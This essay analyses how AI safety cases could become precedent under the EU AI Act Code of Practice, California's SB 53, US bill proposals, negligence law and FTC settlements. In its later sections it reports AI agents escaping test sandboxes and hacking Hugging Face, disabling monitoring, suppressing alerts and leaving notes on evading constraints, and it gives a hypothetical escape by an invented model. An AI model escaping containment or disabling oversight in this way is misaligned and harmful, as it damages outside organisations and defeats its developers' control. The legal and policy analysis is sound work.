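The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice explaining how to do this, using comments from developers and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission reports that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate tool for this purpose. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers have signed.

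Much of the Code was already familiar to the companies. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies and, for most of the safety measures, found relevant passages from at least five of them. A relevant passage doesn't prove that a company did what the measure requires, or even that it promised to. But the overlap made it difficult for the industry to object that the drafters had invented the whole Code.

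The Code soon influenced company frameworks in turn. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a template that companies could adapt, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's survey of company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public framework for both the EU and California, defines the risk of cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Code.

The Code also made OpenAI write about subjects that its own policy had left out. METR's survey lists three areas for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort an election. OpenAI's new framework covers manipulation but describes its approach as "exploratory". The Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four risks,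 but the public framework sets out none for manipulation, so someone will have to decide whether its treatment of that risk is adequate.

Company practice can also change what the Code requires without anyone amending it. Signatories must keep their frameworks "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If one developer invents a clearly better test, others may have to match it. This is a promising way for a norm to spread, but it also gives a small group of regulated companies a large say in the minimum standard they must meet.

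### The framework and the model report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with catastrophic harm. Each signatory writes a framework for all its models. The framework must set out risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and the safeguards each tier would require. It must also include an estimate of when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The signatory must justify the tiers, check at least once a year whether it has followed the framework, and explain every change in a changelog.

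A model report is much closer to a safety case. Before release, the developer must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Anthropic listed such conditions voluntarily in its pilot report. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. That explanation would have helped the reviewers who couldn't tell what part DeepMind's scheming case had played. For each relevant test, the developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so others can check its interpretation of the results.

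That someone is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It gets the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. For the public, signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. The first of the five conditions for precedent, that the reasoning is public, is therefore only partly met.

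### Treating a new model like an accepted one

The Code contains something close to a formal rule of precedent. A developer can do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, with a separate comparison for each risk. The reference model has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its report.
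2. The developer knows enough about how the model works. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models. It presumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to satisfy three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
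2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer can ignore negligible errors, and also minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There is no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and no other reason to think the risk has risen that much.

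The developer must explain in the model report how it met all these conditions, and must leave a wide margin for uncertainty. In return, it doesn't have to arrange independent outside testing, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of the report. A model that qualifies for every risk is also exempt from six-monthly updates.

This is the reverse of distinguishing a precedent, because the developer has to show that no relevant difference exists. The Code also covers the equivalent of overruling. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

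The Code has no judge. The AI Office has to receive the reference model's report but doesn't have to agree with it. Models released before July 2025 qualify as reference models without any assessment under the Code. A developer usually follows the precedent of its own earlier decision about its own model, because few companies will give a rival their weights and internal test results. Two developers could therefore build up separate lines of comparison from different starting points, each consistent only with itself. The public may never see either line, since the Code doesn't require publication for a model that qualifies through such a comparison.

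The provision might also let small increases in capability add up across models. Suppose Larch 2, the invented model from earlier, completes 4 of 60 laboratory tasks and passes a full assessment. Larch 3 completes 5, and its developer treats it as similarly safe. The developer then wants to use Larch 3 as the reference model for Larch 4, which completes 6. A reference model released since July 2025 must have been through the full assessment, and the Code describes similarly safe models as exempt from parts of it. The better reading is that Larch 3 doesn't qualify until the developer has done the missing parts, so Larch 4 must be compared with Larch 2. But the developer could argue that an assessment with permitted omissions is still complete, and that Larch 3 therefore qualifies. The AI Office could close this gap by publishing a one-sentence clarification.

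Developers can also loosen a standard when they restate it in their own frameworks. Under the Code, a developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". Under its own framework, OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". This wording adds "materially" and leaves out the model's tendencies and the tools it can use. OpenAI may apply the Code's stricter wording in practice, but only the AI Office can insist on it.

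### What the AI Office can decide

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase them. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

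The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) give the Commission strong powers. When it evaluates a model, it can demand the same access that the provider's employees have, including to the weights, and can require the provider to stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. A provider that faces a fine sees the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.

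This makes the Commission a full deciding body whose decisions a court can review, but not a licensing authority. A developer submits its model report by the day of release and doesn't have to wait for an answer. Silence from the AI Office does not count as acceptance, and nobody could cite it as such. Most of the Commission's reasoned decisions will probably concern suspected failures. The closest a developer could get to a favourable ruling would be a decision to close proceedings because there were no grounds for a fine.

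Other developers may or may not be able to read that decision. The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its legal acts, so the company concerned would learn them. But neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish its decisions, though the regulation contains detailed rules on protecting business secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, does require the Commission to publish comparable decisions. The Commission could still publish its AI decisions voluntarily, and whether it does will matter more for precedent than the size of any fine.

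Many questions may never reach a decision. In an explanation of its new powers, the European Commission calls private "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if dialogue isn't sufficient. Private dialogue is a sensible way to fix a problem quickly, but if one developer learns in a meeting that its safety margin is too thin, its competitors don't learn from it.

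Private dialogue also makes the regulator depend on the companies' cooperation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, that an AI Office official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its obligations to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. A small office that negotiates in private with a few very large companies is at risk of capture, even if its staff are good.

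The first real test may come from incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was looking into both companies and lawyers were disputing whether the AI Act applied. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had so far sent only requests for information, but might open formal proceedings in December or January.

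Whether the Act covers risks from internal testing is the kind of disputed legal question that could lead to a holding. If the Commission decided that it does and published its reasons, every other developer would have to take that decision into account. If the Commission accepted private assurances instead, the question would remain open for the next company.

### California and the meaning of a published framework

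California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists some of the subjects the framework must cover, including assessment before a model's release or extensive internal use, the use of third parties, and the security of unreleased weights. Each company decides what to promise on the required subjects and is then legally bound to keep those promises.

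Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, though they can redact trade secrets and dangerous details. They confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. No state body approves a framework or a model. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

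The first public dispute about the law concerned the meaning of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

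OpenAI's reading has some merit, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. But that argument concerns what the rule should have said. People who rely on a published framework have only its words, and a company that finds an ambiguity just before a release has an obvious interest in resolving it in its own favor. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and treating frameworks similarly would give developers a good reason to write clearly. However, SB 53 protects a company's statements about compliance if it makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. Only a court could decide whether a self-serving but plausible reading qualifies, and only if the attorney general brought a case.

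OpenAI's two frameworks also raise the question of which one critics can hold the company to. OpenAI identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework under SB 53, and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond legal requirements. Separating promises this way lets a company make ambitious ones without fear of a lawsuit. But a critic who catches OpenAI breaking the Preparedness Framework may have cited the wrong document. The critic's best reply is that OpenAI also describes the two frameworks as "together" setting out its practices.

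### Proposals for a deciding body

Several proposals would give someone in the United States the authority that California withholds. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three congressional proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, relies on outside auditors instead. According to Reuters (December 2026), six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

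| Proposal | Who would judge | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department regulator | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's plan | Government, after mandatory risk assessments and outside testing | Power to block risky training |
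| White House Accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |

The MONITOR Act would probably produce the most precedents, because the regulator would have to decide about every advanced model, including the safe ones. If a regulator acts only against dangerous models, developers learn what is unacceptable but not what is sufficient. The FRONTIER Act would depend on precedent the most, because its regulator would have no binding standards and would have to work out what "dangerous" means case by case. Developers would have little besides earlier decisions to guide them.

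The Accord has the weakest claim to creating a deciding body. An auditor may be very useful to the company that hires it, but its opinion doesn't bind another company's auditor. The company also pays the auditor's fees, which is a well-known way for auditors to lose their independence. If a few auditors worked for all six companies and applied the same published standards, they could still make audit opinions somewhat more consistent. The timetable is awkward, though, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

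Supporters of stronger oversight also face the charge that they would benefit from it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A large developer can afford mandatory assessments and outside tests more easily than a small one can. But the plan would also let the government stop that developer's training runs, and it would be odd for a company that expects to control the regulator to want that.

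### Writing rules first or gathering evidence first

The EU Code makes the case for early rules in its recitals, and its chairs write in an accompanying statement that "Europe cannot afford to get this wrong." In the recitals, signatories recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". On this view, a lack of data is a reason to act, because a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of the risk.

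California chose a different order, in which companies first disclose evidence about their safeguards and that evidence informs later rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed the principle of "trust but verify", and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Trust but Verify* as a guide to carrying out SB 53. They concede that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks, but warn that "responding prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies". The companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, and government bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

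Experience so far partly supports both sides. Anthropic's fixed lists of safeguards went out of date quickly, which is a good reason not to write detailed technical thresholds into a statute. But OpenAI addressed manipulation in its framework only because of a written rule, and voluntary evidence, however much there was, would not have made the companies use the same definitions. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to supply their own number.

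"Trust but verify" also requires people who can verify. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and should not stop at SB 53. Few people are suited to this work. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the Californian office that receives the companies' confidential reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit their advice, but they show how hard it will be to find verifiers without ties to the companies.

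Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, suggests a compromise that would directly help precedent. She argues that the AI Office enforces criteria that providers largely define, and that many of the providers' seemingly technical choices are value judgments. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model was able but unwilling to help. This is the cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an equally dangerous model.

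Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Each developer would explain its choice at each point, and the Office would not dictate the answer. Reviewers could compare developers' choices at the same points and see when one company was consistently more lenient than the rest. Her proposal would require revising the Code. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, so the first opportunity could come in mid-2027.

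## Published safety cases as evidence in negligence suits

Anyone injured by an AI developer can sue it without waiting for a regulator. The court must then decide whether the company took reasonable care, and safety cases published by the company and its rivals would be useful evidence. This is the only way safety cases could enter the common law itself. A court would use them to work out what the law requires of a careful developer, and its ruling on that question could bind later courts, although the safety cases themselves would not be precedents.

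### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. The Buick case was about duty. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it and whether the breach caused the injury.

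Frontier developers in the United States already owe a duty of care, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to people or damage to their property, even if no contract or statute mentions those people. The duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm is narrower, which matters for AI because an agent that steals data may cause no physical damage.

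Courts consider earlier decisions, expert opinion, statutes and industry customs when deciding what reasonable care required. Ignoring a safety practice that most of the industry follows is strong evidence of negligence. Following it is evidence of care, but under the leading case, which involved tugboats, a court can still find that the whole industry was careless.

### *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. A radio station in Arlington had broadcast a forecast of increasing winds. Four other northbound tugs received it or a similar report and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The captains of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had only their private radios, which didn't work, so they carried on.

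The barge and cargo owners argued that the tugs should have had working radios. The trial judge agreed, partly because he found that nearly all coastal tugs carried them. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York concluded from the same evidence that only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. He held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and "Courts must in the end say what is required". Strictly, he ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy, a term from shipping law, but lawyers treat the decision as a general statement about custom and negligence.

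Hand's reasoning depended on a comparison of costs. A suitable radio was cheap, worked reliably if someone maintained it, and gave a captain two forecasts a day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he turned the comparison into a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

*burden of the precaution < probability of the injury × size of the loss*

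Hand's famous remark about a whole industry lagging behind may not have been part of the holding. He added that tug owners had no custom about radios, since some supplied them and some did not. He thought a court could then at least say of the owners who had found radios necessary that "they were right, and the others too slack". A plaintiff suing an AI developer could often rely on this narrower point. Every company safety policy that METR counted includes safeguards on deployed models, which looks like a custom. Little more than half include tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, so those tests are more like radios on tugs in 1928.

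### A safeguard that two rivals have described

Suppose the developer of Larch 2, the invented model from earlier, is testing how well Larch 3 can hack. A year ago, two rivals published safety cases describing a cut-off that ends a test as soon as an agent contacts any address outside an approved list. The developer has no such cut-off, and its staff read the logs on Monday mornings. Over a weekend, Larch 3 escapes and takes over the computers of a cold-storage company. The freezers shut down, and $20 million worth of food thaws.

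| Element | The storage company's evidence | The developer's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer's own safety case lists escape during testing as a risk to outsiders | Nobody could have foreseen damage to freezers |
| Breach | Two rivals had described the cut-off and what it cost them | Most developers do without one, and the rivals redacted the details needed to build it |
| Causation | One rival reported that the cut-off stopped 46 of 50 staged escapes | Larch 3 is a better hacker than the rival's model and would have got around it |
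| Harm | The spoiled food | The food was worth less than $20 million |

A developer sued for not having a cut-off could argue that most developers don't have one either. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* made the same kind of argument about radios, and it would probably fail here for the same reason, which is that common practice in an industry doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care. The developer would have a stronger defense if the published safety case were heavily redacted, because such a document can show that a precaution exists without showing that anyone else could have copied it.

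A court would then need numbers to apply Hand's formula. Suppose the cut-off costs $2 million a year, mostly in interrupted tests. Without it, the chance of a harmful escape is 10 per cent a year and the average loss is $50 million. If the cut-off would prevent four escapes in five, it prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × $50 million × 0.8, or $4 million a year. That is more than it costs, so leaving it out was negligent. If the chance of escape is only 4 per cent, the expected loss prevented falls to $1.6 million and the developer wins. The developer's own safety case may well be the best source for that probability.

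A plaintiff can generally use the defendant's own statements against it, including its safety case. She can also use a rival's safety case to show that the defendant had been warned, but to prove that the cut-off it describes works, she will normally need a witness whom the defendant can cross-examine. Both documents have to predate the accident, because the court judges the defendant by what it could have known at the time.

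A careful developer could use the same material in its defence. If Larch's developer had installed the cut-off and the model had escaped anyway, the rivals' safety cases would help show that the developer took customary care. A court could still decide that everyone's cut-off was inadequate, but juries tend to be persuaded when a defendant did what its most careful competitors did.

Publishing a safety case may also create a new duty for the developer. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who volunteers to protect others must do so with reasonable care if they rely on that protection. A developer that promises to monitor its test agents around the clock may have taken on such a task. Michael Lines made a claim of this type, along with one for ordinary negligence, when he sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to the caption of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*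 (2026). Florida pleaded negligence the same month in a suit over ChatGPT's safety for users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that creates a computer worm during testing. The worm gets through a weakness in the developer's containment and damages machines around the world. Something similar but milder happened two years later.

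On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the summary of the state's complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them went further. METR, which investigated the break-in, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

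A negligence lawyer would be most interested in what OpenAI knew beforehand. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They also listed earlier warning signs from press reports: one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

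Other escapes would help to show that the risk was foreseeable. According to the public broadcaster KQED, a researcher at Anthropic dared an early Mythos model to get out of a sealed-off system, and in April it did so and sent the researcher a message. If a developer publishes such an escape, its competitors will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the next one. The day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

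### California's case against OpenAI

California began a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued the company on 16 November. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) does not list negligence among the claims. The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. Neither requires the state to prove that it was itself injured. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices in question.

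The evidence would still be much the same as in a negligence suit. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company knew the risk. It argues that OpenAI's assurances about robust monitoring and secure sandboxes misled the public because the company broke its own internal policies. It also relies on OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

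Two of the documents came out after the attack. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a November research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither can show what OpenAI knew in July, but both bear on whether the danger continues, which matters when a plaintiff seeks an injunction.

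OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the rest, but under *The T.J. Hooper* matching industry practice isn't a complete defence to negligence. A problem that every lab has identified is also foreseeable, which would weaken OpenAI's defence. OpenAI has a stronger argument against California's complaint that it deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments. A developer often has to do this to find out what a model is capable of, and a safety case without such tests would be worth little. The dispute should then be about how good the containment was.

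No ruling had been reported by early December. If the case goes to trial, a judge will probably decide it without a jury, so there should be written reasons, but a California trial court's reasons don't bind other courts. The case would set a precedent only if it were appealed and the appeal court published its opinion.

### The suit by Public Citizen and others

Four days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and do not plead negligence.

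The nonprofits' main evidence is the companies' own statements. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits say they agree with these predictions.

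These dramatic quotations would be less useful in a negligence suit than a paragraph about a cut-off, because they show that the companies foresaw terrible harm but not which reasonable precaution they left out. The barge owners could point to a radio as the missing precaution. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, which leaves stopping as the only precaution. A court applying Hand's formula would have to count everything society would lose by stopping as part of the burden.

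Unlike California, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits must also have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about to sue under this law, although California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count resources it had to divert. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

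### From verdicts to rules

Even a clear victory for a plaintiff might create little law. If a jury found that Larch's developer should have installed a cut-off, it would normally give its verdict without reasons, and another jury could decide the opposite about an identical company. *The T.J. Hooper* became a precedent partly because judges try shipping cases without juries, so Hand had findings to review and a reason to explain his decision.

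Judges have occasionally tried to turn negligence verdicts into fixed rules. In 1927, the US Supreme Court, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, said that a driver who can't tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later, the Court limited that rule in an opinion by Benjamin Cardozo, because getting out could be useless or even dangerous if the train arrived while the driver was walking back to his car. A judge who ruled in 2026 that every sandbox needs a particular cut-off might well be making the same mistake.

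Van der Merwe and colleagues expect state courts to disagree about when developers are liable for models that help criminals, just as those courts have disagreed about when gun manufacturers are liable for shootings. They also concede that most viable claims settle before judgment. Published settlements can create norms, as the Federal Trade Commission's have in privacy, but private ones are usually confidential. A company that expects many lawsuits can also settle the ones it is likely to lose and fight the ones it is likely to win, which tilts the precedents in its favour, an advantage the legal scholar Marc Galanter described in 1974. This is a subtle form of capture, although van der Merwe and colleagues are probably right that many courts in many states are harder to influence than one agency.

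Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for tugs. The ruling on radios came four years after the barges sank, and ChatGPT did not exist four years before California sued OpenAI. A catastrophe could easily happen before the first appeal court rules, and damages would then do little because a company can't pay more than it has. Judges also sometimes limit liability when losses are enormous. Supporters of tort law can reply that the threat of a long lawsuit changes a company's behaviour well before judgment. Smaller accidents can also let courts rule early. The Hugging Face break-in is an unusually good case for developing a standard because it exposed a failure of containment without killing anyone.

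### The incentive to find out less

The objection that bears most directly on safety cases is that the prospect of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), who favours negligence law, raises it in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Because society depends heavily on the same developers to discover those risks, he considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

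California's suit shows why a company's lawyers might worry about publishing safety cases. OpenAI published research on how hard its models are to supervise, and the state used it against the company within weeks. California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, it is how one would expect a company to behave when candour adds to its legal risk.

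Liability could produce safety cases that are detailed about safeguards and vague about gaps. A developer that publishes a safeguard it already uses loses little and exposes rivals that lack it to stronger negligence claims, whereas admitting a weakness it hasn't fixed helps the next plaintiff. Keeping weaknesses in an internal report gives limited protection, because a plaintiff can usually force a company to hand over relevant documents once a suit begins. A cynical developer's safest course is to avoid running tests that might reveal weaknesses. Courts reduce the problem slightly by refusing to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, but that protection often doesn't extend to a report on what went wrong.

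Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence to alternatives such as strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He argues that negligence is flexible enough for models that do many different things, and takes more account of their benefits to others. But he would have courts extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injuries when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. That could help a company in Hugging Face's position if its losses were purely financial. He would also have courts adopt a malfunction doctrine, under which, if a model did something like an intentional tort or crime, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness.

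The malfunction doctrine would give developers less reason to avoid testing their models and keeping records. If a break-in by an AI agent were enough to get the plaintiff to a jury, a developer with no tests or records would have nothing to show in its defence, while a thorough safety case would become valuable. But the plaintiff would have less need to prove which safeguard was missing, so other developers might learn less from such trials about which safeguards to install.

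Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change to liability law would be enough. He wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks properly before anyone is hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues would also choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Regulation and tort law can reinforce each other, since courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence. If a statute required every developer to test for escapes and record the results, a company that had avoided looking could no longer use its ignorance as a defence.

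## Privacy norms built from US Federal Trade Commission settlements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, publishes its settlements, unlike most parties to negligence suits. Since the late 1990s it has accused well over a hundred companies of mishandling personal data. Nearly all of them settled, so judges have ruled on very few of the accusations. Lawyers still came to treat the settlements as law. Like the settlements, published safety cases are detailed, and hardly any court or regulator has ruled on them.

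### Deception and unfairness

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it banned "unfair methods of competition" and deliberately left the agency to work out, case by case, which methods were unfair. In 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", to protect consumers as well as competitors. A company deceives consumers if, for example, it breaks a promise in its privacy policy. A practice can be unfair even if it breaks no promise, but only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence.

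The FTC narrowed its unfairness test after Congress objected to how broadly the agency had used it. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) that in 1978 the agency tried to ban all advertising to children, partly on the ground that it was immoral. Congress responded by cutting off the agency's funding for several days. In 1980 the FTC set out a narrower test in a letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote part of it into the statute.

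The FTC can also write general rules about unfair practices, but the procedure is so burdensome that by 2010 the agency had not used it for 32 years. It has mostly relied on individual cases instead.

### What a settlement contains

FTC staff usually investigate in secret. If the commissioners vote to go ahead, the agency issues a complaint alleging what the company did and why it was unlawful. A consent order then sets out what the company must do in future. The company can sign without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to have a court review the order. The public normally has 30 days to comment before the FTC decides whether to make the order final.

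A typical order forbids the company to repeat the conduct. It may also require a written security or privacy programme, with an independent assessment every two years. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, examined 154 settlements and found that 86 had provisions lasting 20 years. They suggest that companies fear these years of assessments more than fines, which the FTC usually can't impose for a first violation.

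Companies have good reasons to settle. They often pay nothing at first, whereas a lawsuit is expensive and could set a precedent against them. The FTC also tends to choose cases it is likely to win. David Vladeck, who used to run its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff "wouldn't bring a close case" to the commissioners.

### Solove and Hartzog's argument

All but six of the 154 complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed had an accompanying settlement. Legally, a consent order works like a contract between the FTC and one company and doesn't bind anyone else. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements were nevertheless the "functional equivalent" of common law because of how people used them.

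Christopher Wolf, who led a large law firm's privacy practice, read every FTC order as soon as it came out. Other firms sent their clients detailed analyses of new settlements. Lawyers for companies under investigation cited earlier complaints and orders as precedent, and so did FTC staff in internal memos proposing new cases. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, said the agency intended this because it was too small to pursue every offender. It used each order to warn all companies that did the same thing, and if they ignored the warning, it could send them letters or bring more cases.

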